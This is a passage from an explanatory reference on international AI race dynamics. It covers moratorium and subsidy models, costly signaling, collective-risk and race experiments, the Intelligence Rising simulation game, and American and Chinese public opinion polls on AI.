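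The price also depends heavily on the settings. For a laggard with a C of 1, it falls to 0.06 if W is 0.7, to 0.08 if the gap is 0.3, and to 0.02 if uncertainty is 0.2. These figures can't be converted into dollars because they are fractions of the value a government places on AI supremacy. If a government values supremacy very highly, 17% of that value could exceed any plausible aid budget.

The calculation leaves out the cost of monitoring, which could be large. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges in a footnote that without ways to verify an agreement, a moratorium could be unfeasible even if it served both states' interests. The calculation also assumes that the payment has no effect on the race, which is unrealistic if the laggard wants chips or know-how instead of money.

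### Paying in technology

Suppose the frontrunner shares enough technology to close the gap completely. A laggard with a C of 1 now expects 0.50 from pausing, up from 0.27. But it also expects 0.57 from racing, up from 0.44, so it still needs a payment of 0.07 to pause. This leaves the frontrunner with 0.43, whereas it would have kept 0.56 if it had made a cash payment of 0.17 instead. Having lost its lead, the frontrunner is also more tempted to race, and needs a C of at least 1.59 to keep to a joint pause, up from 0.39.

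*Safety Not Guaranteed* gives another reason for caution about aid. It models when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Aid that helped it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology.

Sharing technology looks better if the recipient leaves the race for good. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe a working paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager that uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its example. Stafford and Trager find that a leader has reason to share some technology with a laggard if the laggard leaves the race in return, provided the two are not too close in capability. A laggard far behind gives up little by leaving, and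 the leader can share something useful without creating an equal. In AI, the leader would also need to be sure that the laggard could not use the new technology to rejoin the race secretly.

### Subsidies when rivals disagree about safety

Jensen and colleagues built a separate model to study a different kind of aid, in which an outside party makes computing power cheaper for one competitor. No competitor can pause in this model. Each buys computing power and divides it between making its AI system perform better and making it safer. The letters below are unrelated to those in the moratorium model.

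- Performance: p = B × X_p^β
- Safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power that go to performance and safety. B and A measure how productive each use is, and the exponents β and α determine how quickly the results grow as computing power increases. The exponent θ determines how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. For example, if α is 0.5 and θ is 1, a developer that doubles its system's performance needs four times as much computing power for safety to keep s the same.

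A competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its chance of avoiding a disaster is s/(1 + s), which is 80% when s is 4. A winner that avoids a disaster gets 1, a loser gets nothing, and after a disaster every competitor loses d.

Competitors differ in their perception of risk because they hold different beliefs about A. A competitor that believes A is high thinks safety is cheap and sees little need to spend on it, while one that believes A is low is more cautious. In the main example, the true value of A is 10. One competitor knows this, the other thinks A is higher, and each knows what the other believes. The subsidy halves the price of computing power for whichever competitor receives it.

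Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the more cautious competitor reliably improves safety only if the two sides disagree widely about how hard safety is. A competitor that thinks safety is trivially easy will neglect it however much computing power it has, so the subsidy should go to its rival. If the cautious side is only somewhat more cautious, subsidizing it often lowers overall safety. Even with a large disagreement, the case for favoring the cautious side fails if the loser's system can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, presumably because the overconfident competitor remains dangerous after it has lost.

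The result changes again if the competitors agree about how hard safety is but disagree about how bad a disaster would be. In one example, d is twice as high for one competitor as for the other, and subsidizing the *less* worried one gives the safer outcome at every value of θ tested. Jensen and colleagues explain this by how each side responds to pressure. If the worried competitor gets the subsidy, its rival reduces safety to keep up, and the worried competitor may not be able to make up for that. If the less worried competitor gets it, its lead lets it spend more on safety, and its worried rival won't give up much safety to catch up.

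Unlike a competitor that believes the problem is already solved, the less worried competitor in this case still understands what safety requires, so it buys more safety once it can afford to. However, subsidizing the less worried side is not always better. When Jensen and colleagues made A ten times higher and halved B, subsidizing the more worried competitor was better at high values of θ.

If governments behave like these competitors, a donor needs to know what they disagree about as well as which is more afraid. A government that wrongly believes its engineers have solved the control problem would be a poor recipient of computing power. One that understands the problem but thinks it could tolerate a disaster might be a better recipient than its more worried rival.

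A large enough subsidy to one side makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized side can turn to safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely unless θ is low. This result assumes that better performance has no value beyond winning, which is doubtful for AI, since a state would want more capable systems even without a rival.

The equations were too complex for Jensen and colleagues to prove these claims, so they had a computer solve the model at chosen sets of values and accepted a claim if it held at every one. They call the results "robust observations", but exceptions could exist between the points they checked. The model also assumes an outside party that only wants safety, but in the race between the United States and China, the state with the most control over advanced chips is one of the competitors. In the model, the recipient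 can spend its subsidized computing power however it likes. Jensen and colleagues leave for later work a contract that would offer cheaper computing in return for a promised level of safety.

### Why stated fear is weak evidence

Any state that pays for restraint has to judge how worried the other side is, and it can't rely on what that side says. States may exaggerate a danger to slow a rival down or to justify withholding technology from it, or play the danger down to avoid limits on their own industry.

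A laggard could exaggerate its concern and later understate it in the same negotiation. An unworried laggard gains by appearing worried until a payment is on offer, after which a worried laggard gains by playing down its concern. A laggard with a C of 2 that passes for one with a C of 1 collects 0.17 instead of 0.07.

Suppose a frontrunner with a C of 2 knows that the laggard's C is either 1 or 2 but not which. An offer of 0.17, payable only if the laggard keeps to the pause, is enough in either case to make the laggard keep to it. An offer of 0.07 is cheaper, but a laggard with a C of 1 would sign the agreement and then race. If the frontrunner thinks the chance that the laggard's C is 1 is below 20%, it does better on average with the cheaper offer. The agreement can then collapse even though there was a price at which both states would have kept to it.

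Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, finds a similar problem in a model where states hide how vulnerable an agreement would make them. A vulnerable state is one that would be badly hurt if cooperation later broke down, and others should compensate it for taking that risk. But a state that is not vulnerable has a reason to claim that it is, because the claim brings in compensation if its partner is not vulnerable either and avoids having to pay any if its partner is. A forum where states can talk does not solve this, and deep cooperation between unequal partners fails even when the gains would easily cover the compensation.

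In Urpelainen's model, the more vulnerable state sometimes pays the less vulnerable one. Similarly, the state with more to fear from having no agreement on AI may end up paying for one. But the states in the model hide how much they would lose from a broken agreement, rather than how dangerous they think a technology is, so the model supports the argument about AI only by analogy.

Warnings about AI are also hard to interpret because announcing a danger can be a way to advertise an achievement. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive later described the presentation as "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders protect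 themselves, but it also signals the laboratory's progress to a rival, which may then speed up.

The laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. In one of Ding's examples, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Paying laboratories to publish can make accidents more likely. With a larger reward, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the overall risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could issue warnings. A confidential channel to defenders works better. When Ding adds one to the original example, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

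Ding's model is about companies, and its numbers are illustrative. But if states reason the same way, a government's silence about a danger does not show that it sees none, because it may have found the danger in its own most advanced system.

### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an action that a trustworthy state is willing to take and an untrustworthy one is not. Andrew Kydd's central theoretical result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that such signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

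*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model. A benign state gets 2 if both sides cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other, while a hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Either kind gets −1 if the other exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a number that makes the stakes smaller or larger.

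If the first-round stakes are very small, a hostile state cooperates to win trust and cheat later. If they are very large, even a benign state is afraid to cooperate. Between these extremes, only benign states cooperate, so cooperating shows that a state is benign. Kydd concluded that benign states can always find suitable stakes, however little they trust each other at first.

Those stakes may be hard to find. According to a calculation made for this reference from the payoffs, if each state thinks the other has a one-third chance of being benign, the first-round stakes must be between 67% and 200% of the second-round stakes. If each puts the chance at only 10%, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. A diplomat who cannot measure the other side's payoffs could easily set stakes outside that range.

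Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory with 321 people, mostly students, who played for small sums of money. Medium stakes worked best, as predicted. But when trust was low, pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even at medium stakes. This contradicts Kydd's claim that initial distrust does not matter, although the experiment was not framed in terms of AI or states.

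Pausing AI development meets Kydd's condition reasonably well. If the frontrunner pauses, a laggard with no fear of catastrophe loses 0.26 by joining, while a laggard with a C of 3 loses nothing. Joining without payment is therefore some evidence that a laggard is worried, but joining for a payment of 0.26 is not, because every laggard would accept it. A frontrunner that wants to learn how worried its rival is should ask for a small unpaid step before it offers any money.

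Inspections could also serve as a signal, but they reveal how capable a state is, which can itself be dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead.

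Which effect is stronger depends on the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is safer up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. Decisiveness is the inverse of the uncertainty in the moratorium model, so the settings used above correspond to a decisiveness of 10, where public knowledge adds to the danger. Doubling the uncertainty would lower decisiveness to 5, where public knowledge reduces the danger. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that inspections are safer early in a race than near its end.

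Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a signal that was too easy to send to be useful. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The boast was false, but the United States already feared that it was far behind and responded with a rapid buildup. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Khrushchev was bluffing about strength, but a bluff about fear could fail in the same way if the rival believes it and doesn't react as intended. For example, a state that exaggerates the danger of AI to slow its rival might convince the rival that the state is close to a breakthrough.

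### What unequal perceptions add to the cost of governance

Unequal perceptions can make an agreement more expensive in several ways, but the models support some of these much better than others.

| Cost | How unequal perceptions could raise it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Side payments | A less worried laggard wants more for pausing | Derived from the moratorium model |
| Verification | A less worried laggard is more tempted to cheat | Partly derived: it takes a higher chance of detection to deter it, but no model includes the cost of inspections |
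| Weaker common standards | The less worried state holds out for looser rules | Partly derived, for safety practices rather than treaty rules |
| Bargaining time | States hide their fears to get better terms | Argued; the models derive delay from other causes |
| Duplicated testing | Each state tests for the dangers it ranks highest | Argued only |

The clearest result is the extra cost of side payments. Each one-unit fall in the laggard's C adds about 0.09 to the payment needed to sustain a pause. Unequal perceptions raise this cost only when the laggard is the less worried side. Two states that both have a C of 2 need a payment of 0.07, but if the laggard's C rises to 3 and the frontrunner's falls to 1, they need no payment, although they still have to trust each other.

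Emery-Xu and colleagues provide some support for the claim about standards. In their model, expected safety rises or stays the same as the average cost of a disaster increases. A state that cares more about disasters chooses less safety against a careless rival than against one as careful as itself. They illustrate this with democracies and autocracies, assuming that democracies care more about avoiding disasters. However, this result is about states acting on their own, and a treaty might hold both to a higher standard. Urpelainen does show agreements becoming shallower, but this happens because states hide their vulnerability.

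The argument about bargaining time is plausible but less secure. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) shows why an agreement that is easy to enforce may be slow to negotiate. In its model, states first bargain over terms and then repeatedly decide whether to keep to them. If they care a lot about the future, they are less likely to cheat, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for a long time. A permanent limit on AI could therefore take longer to negotiate than a temporary one. But this delay arises even if both states see the danger the same way. The calculation with an unknown C shows how hidden fears can cause an agreement to fail, but it doesn't show how much they would prolong the talks.

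No model discussed here includes testing. One argument is that a government worried about hackers would test an AI system for different things than a government worried about political content, and that neither would accept the other's results as enough. Developers would then pay for both sets of tests. Differences in policy do not always lead to separate tests, though, since Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together despite their different approaches to Chinese models.

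## Experiments and simulation games

In the formal models, decision-makers weigh danger against advantage and act on the result. Experimenters can test whether people do this by varying the danger in a game. The results conflict. In a recent experiment modeled on an AI race, raising the maximum danger from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference to how recklessly people played. In experiments modeled on climate change, where a whole group shares the loss, people responded strongly to the danger and to what they knew about it.

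### A two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online raced for a prize. The instructions described two companies competing for "technological supremacy" and mentioned neither states nor AI. In each round, both players chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. An unsafe move also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

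A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had moved unsafely in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. In the main analysis, which covers 338 people from the second round on, players made the unsafe move 55.8% of the time when the maximum was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%.

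After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10% version, in which players moved unsafely 64.0% of the time. This suggests that people do respond to danger when the contrast is large enough, but the evidence is weak. The 10% sessions began after the others had finished, and 69% of the players in them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

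The payoffs may explain why the step from 60% to 90% changed so little. The table shows a player's expected points from a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| How the two players move | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

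A higher maximum risk makes an all-out race ruinous, but it hardly reduces the expected reward for a single unsafe move against a safe rival, because that move wins the whole prize at a risk of at most 10%. Players therefore had almost the same incentive to make one unsafe move in all three versions, and almost the same reason to fear that their rival would. So those who ignored the difference between 60% and 90% were not necessarily indifferent to danger.

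### How players reacted to their rivals

After their predictions were refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for what did predict unsafe play, and found that the rival's last move was the best predictor. If a player had just moved safely, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of moving unsafely next (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) by 1.84. That would raise a 50% chance to 65%. If the player had just moved unsafely, the multiplier was 2.74, although the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

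The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, for which the evidence is more mixed. The next table adds up the coefficients from the same regression to show how being one more step behind changed the odds of an unsafe move.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Odds of an unsafe move multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1.34 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.84 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.81 |

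Falling behind was clearly associated with more unsafe play only after both players had moved safely. After a player's own unsafe move, it was associated with slightly safer play. Fernández Domingos and Han directly test only the first association, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant if the regression omits the player's first-round move.

Both findings also weaken in the researchers' preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. After a safe move by the player, an unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds that the player's next move is unsafe by 1.33, but neither this effect nor that of race position is significant at the 5% level. Players may therefore have copied each other less than the main analysis suggests. The effect of falling behind may also be due to the rules. Only winners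 could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had little to fear from unsafe moves.

The experiment supports the view that rivalry can make people reckless even when they are not especially inclined to take risks. It does not test whether differences in perceived danger cause recklessness, because both players knew the same maximum risk and could see how much risk the other had built up. A setback also harmed only the winner, so players had no reason to fear the other's carelessness except that it could make them lose the race. Loss of control of an advanced AI system, by contrast, could harm both sides.

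### When the whole group shares the loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a different kind of experiment, the collective-risk social dilemma, in 2008. Each student in a group of six received €40, and the group had ten rounds to pay a total of €120 into a common account. If the group fell short, all its members risked losing whatever they had left. Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance of that loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

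The amounts explain much of this. A player who pays an equal share, €20, keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 when the chance of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. Raising the chance of loss from 10% to 90% therefore made it better for everyone to pay an equal share than for nobody to pay. Even at 90%, half the groups failed because their members did not manage to coordinate.

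Players may know that a catastrophe is possible without knowing what would trigger it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on this situation with 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost a further sum. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

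| Threshold (chips) | Loss if missed | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20, drawn at random | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200, drawn at random | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200, drawn at random | €10 to €20, drawn at random | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce it. With a known threshold of 150, a player whose group is 15 chips short can spend €6 to avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. An expensive chip then costs a player €1 and brings that player €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the group of ten.

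Players in the uncertain groups proposed higher targets than the other groups, about 166 chips on average, but contributed less. Between 75% and 82% of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98% of players with a known threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged. A negotiator who judged the groups by their proposals would have thought the uncertain ones more committed.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg showed that cooperation depends on how uncertain the threshold is. In theory, cooperation should succeed when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fail when it is wide, and players' behavior changed sharply around the predicted dividing line. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none, since groups facing one cooperate more than groups with no threshold, according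 to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

Loss of control over AI resembles the case with an uncertain threshold, since no government knows how capable a system must be before its operators can no longer stop it. Two governments could agree on how terrible losing control would be and still fail to hold back. Research that narrowed the range of plausible danger points might do more for cooperation than further warnings about severity. The moratorium model cannot be used to test this because it has no threshold, and the danger in it depends on whether the winner raced.

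### Players with different amounts to lose

In those experiments, everyone in a group faced the same danger. In *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019), some players had more to lose than others. The experiment put 510 German students into groups of six. Each group had a target of €120, and a group that missed it had a two-thirds chance of disaster. In the basic version, each player was given €40, and disaster took 75% of each player's remaining money. In another version, it took 90% from three players and 60% from the other three, and everyone knew this.

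In an experiment by Waichman and colleagues, 14 of 21 groups with unequal stakes reached the target, compared with eight of 21 groups with equal stakes. The researchers had expected the unequal groups to do worse because their members would have to settle who should pay more. The difference in success rates narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06), and the equal groups did unusually badly. In three earlier experiments that the researchers cite, 50%, 60% and 87% of equal groups succeeded. The safest reading is that unequal stakes did not prevent cooperation.

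The less threatened players were also more generous than self-interest would predict. If nobody paid, they could expect to keep €24 on average. Paying an equal share of the cost left them with €20, yet in successful groups they paid 48% of the total. In the models of an AI race, the state with least to fear can prevent a joint pause if it has enough to gain from racing. These players had nothing to gain from racing, and an equal share meant giving up only €4 for a certain and fair outcome, while a government would be giving up much more.

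Success may depend on whether the least threatened players are also the richest, as a frontrunner that saw little danger would be. Waichman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups succeeded considerably less often when rich players faced a lower risk than poor ones. In their own version, which gave the richer players the smaller losses, 59% of groups succeeded, so groups can still succeed under this combination.

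These players differed in their exposure to a danger, not in their beliefs about it. *Heterogeneity and Social Norms in Collective-Risk Social Dilemma*, a laboratory experiment registered for 2026, also varies exposure, by changing how much money players start with and what share of it they can lose. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) studies differing risks with simulated agents instead of people. It cites the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of countries choosing different safety measures because they judged the risk differently.

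### Why the results differ

The climate experiments and the race experiment gave players different incentives to be careful, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether danger changes behavior. In the climate games, players who paid their share protected themselves along with everyone else, and nobody could win a prize by paying less than the others. In the race, a safe move reduced only the player's own risk and could let the rival win the prize.

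The races also had no threshold. Each unsafe move added a little risk, so no single move made disaster likely. Barrett and Dannenberg's players behaved similarly when they did not know where the threshold was, because each could save money at only a small increase in danger. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict how they played in either this study or Fernández Domingos and Han's.

In competition over AI, governments would all suffer in a catastrophe, as in the climate experiments, but they also compete for a prize, as in the race. Going by these results, greater fear should matter most when it makes restraint the better choice, and very little when a small breach can still win the race at low risk.

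### Arguments about a rival

Survey experiments give randomly chosen groups different arguments and then compare their opinions. An early example is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey of Americans published in 2019, before most people had used an AI chatbot. All respondents read that the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

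Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, but it did not clearly increase support for cooperating with China. Many respondents did not treat military investment and cooperation as opposites. The correlation between the two answers was close to zero (−0.05), and 29% of those who favored cooperation also wanted more military investment.

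Oddly, the same warning worked when it came with Musk's words but not with Hawking's. Readers may have found Musk more persuasive, the appeal to common humanity may have distracted them, or the single effect may have been due to chance. The warning described a danger of war between the two countries, so the study provides little evidence about fear of losing control of AI.

In a newer survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people, before the experimental part, whether AI was an opportunity or a risk for society and whether their country should work with others on global problems even if it lost some sovereignty. Researchers can use the answers to see whether worried people are more internationalist, but not whether worry makes them so, because people held both opinions before the experiment began. To show causation, researchers would have to change how dangerous people think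 AI is, check that the change took hold, and then ask what people would give up for an agreement.

Even a clear effect on the public would be only indirect evidence about states. Officials know more about AI than most voters do, hear warnings from advisers they trust or distrust, and have to consider how a rival will respond. They may also have already heard and dismissed an argument that persuades voters.

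### Role-playing an AI race

In simulation games, players act as governments and companies and have far more choices than "safe" or "unsafe". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. There are usually four teams, two playing states such as the United States and China and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among possible advances in AI and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty offer to a cyberattack. Teams can keep their choices secret, and a facilitator then decides what happens.

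Most sessions had between 8 and 12 players. The groups included think tanks, university courses, AI companies and insurers. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Twenty-one sessions took place in Britain and seven in the United States. None of the in-person sessions took place in China.

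The facilitators remember many of the same things happening. Companies usually raced, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Teams split into national blocs, stole each other's models and sometimes used force over Taiwan. When one bloc was about to win, the other often took military action to stop it. Players did agree to slow down, but they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

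Several of these patterns fit the models, especially the danger that a state about to lose will attack. However, a facilitator's impressions are much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They also compared notes between sessions, so their accounts are not independent. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and the facilitators may remember the dramatic sessions better than the others.

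Some of the findings may come from the game's rules. Intelligence Rising exists partly to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and its rules allow all the teams to lose together. The facilitator also decides how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. Players who concluded that only coordination avoids disaster may therefore have absorbed the designers' existing beliefs. Researchers could test this with a controlled comparison in which some groups play under rules that make advanced AI less dangerous, to see whether those groups race more.

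The players' backgrounds are another problem. The facilitators found China generally more consistent than the United States in trying to reduce risk, but the players were mostly Westerners acting out their own idea of China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. Portraying another country's leaders, and especially their fears, must be harder still.

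The games made the three facilitators much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more convinced that rivals need an agreement guaranteeing each other's autonomy. Their fear and their wish for cooperation grew together, which fits the claim about states. However, they had spent years building a game about this danger, and nobody can say how they would have felt without it.

### A direct test

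Testing whether differences in perceived risk cause states to behave differently would require an experiment in which two players see different evidence about the same danger. They would race for a prize, as in Fernández Domingos and Han's game, but an accident by either would cost both money. One player would get a randomly assigned head start, to separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of being worried.

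The experimenters could create disagreement without lying to anyone. A computer would randomly set the true danger of racing, then show each player a separate set of test results from the imaginary technology. By chance, some players would see more accidents than others. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, showed that private information of this kind can affect cooperation. When players could obtain private hints about an uncertain threshold, the share of groups that met it rose by 12 percentage points. It rose by another 11 points when players could see whether their partner had sought a hint.

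The moratorium model makes clear predictions for such a game. The table uses the model's earlier settings and assumes that both players consider an accident three times as bad as a safe win is good, and that each knows the other's beliefs.

| Frontrunner's estimate of the danger | Laggard's estimate of the danger | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | Joint pause possible, with enough trust |
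| 10% | 15% | Joint pause possible, with enough trust |
| 15% | 10% | Both race |
| 10% | 10% | Both race |

The players disagree by the same amount in the second and third rows, so comparing those rows would show whether it matters which side is less worried. In half the pairs, the players would see each other's test results. If those pairs paused more often, not knowing the other side's fears would be part of the problem. A real experiment would need a larger gap between estimates, because few people would treat 10% and 15% differently.

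The experimenters could test the later steps of the claim by asking each player, before the race, how much of the prize they would give up for a binding pause. They could then offer protective measures for sale and count how often bargaining broke down. If worried players bought more protection but would not give up more of the prize for a pause, fear would affect security practice but not the preference for cooperation.

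The experiment would need fewer than 750 players. It would have eight versions, covering the four rows of the table with and without shared test results. About 46 pairs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Waichman and colleagues' equal and unequal groups. It would be harder to recruit enough officials, but even a small group of them playing the same game would show whether students are a reasonable substitute. If the head start predicted racing and the test results did not, position in the race would explain the players' behavior better than their perception of risk.

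## Surveys, interviews and official texts

An experiment like that could show what happens when two players disagree about a danger, but not whether governments disagree about AI. The evidence on that comes from opinion polls, interviews with experts and published documents. Polls show that the American and Chinese publics feel very differently about AI. Experts in the two countries who talk about extreme risks describe them similarly. The governments list many of the same dangers, but rank them differently and disagree about who causes them.

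In the United States and China, public opinion is probably a poor guide to how much the government fears AI. Americans are among the people most worried about AI, yet their government's 2025 AI Action Plan made winning the AI race a national priority. China's government began regulating algorithms in 2021, although its public is among the most optimistic about AI.

### How worried the public is

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Its report, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), is based on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States and a separate American sample. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, and only Italians matched them, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The share was 19% in India and 16% in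 South Korea. Pew did not survey China.

Worry has grown since then in at least two of these countries. SSRS, a polling company, reports that in a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 American adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a yearly review of polls, reports that nervousness about AI rose more sharply in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country it covers, though from a low level.

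The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, for a report published in June 2026. Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. The most common fears included job losses, misuse and loss of human control.

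Other pollsters have included China. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, cite a 2022 Ipsos poll, and Lawfare cites a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) reports results from the public relations firm Edelman. Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus* quotes newer figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report.

| Survey | View of AI | China | United States | Gap in points |
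|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2022 | More benefits than drawbacks | 78% | 35% | 43 |
| KPMG, 2025 | Benefits outweigh risks | 69% | 35% | 34 |
| Edelman, 2025 | Embrace greater use | 54% | 17% | 37 |
| AI Index Report, 2026 | More beneficial than harmful | Over 85% | Under 45% | Over 40 |

The gap is large whichever wording the pollsters use, but they asked about AI's overall balance of good and harm, not the estimates that matter in the models. Someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe but expects great benefits could count as an optimist in every row. People also have hopes and fears at the same time. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 73% of respondents across the countries surveyed reported benefits from AI, while 79% were concerned about negative outcomes such as deskilling, cyberattacks and loss of privacy.

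People who worry about AI don't necessarily trust the authorities that would have to act. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country, against an average of 54%. It also cites a Pew survey in which a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two states whose agreement would matter most.

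Many people also think the wrong country is ahead in AI. In a 2026 Pew survey, 36% of Americans believed that China led and only 12% that the United States did, according to Seth and Quaggin of the *South China Morning Post*. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries in the Public First poll put China ahead. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest that China is behind, at least in hacking. If American officials shared their public's belief, they would act like the laggard in the moratorium model, which has to be much more worried than the frontrunner before it joins a pause. A state that wrongly believes it is behind could therefore race even when it is worried enough that it would pause if it knew it was ahead.

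### Why the Chinese answers are hard to interpret

Chinese polls show low levels of worry about other risks as well as AI. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries: the G7 states, Brazil, China, India and South Africa. For each of 32 risks, including "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence", respondents rated the overall risk, how soon it might strike, how bad the damage would be, whether it was growing and how prepared their country was. The index combines these five ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

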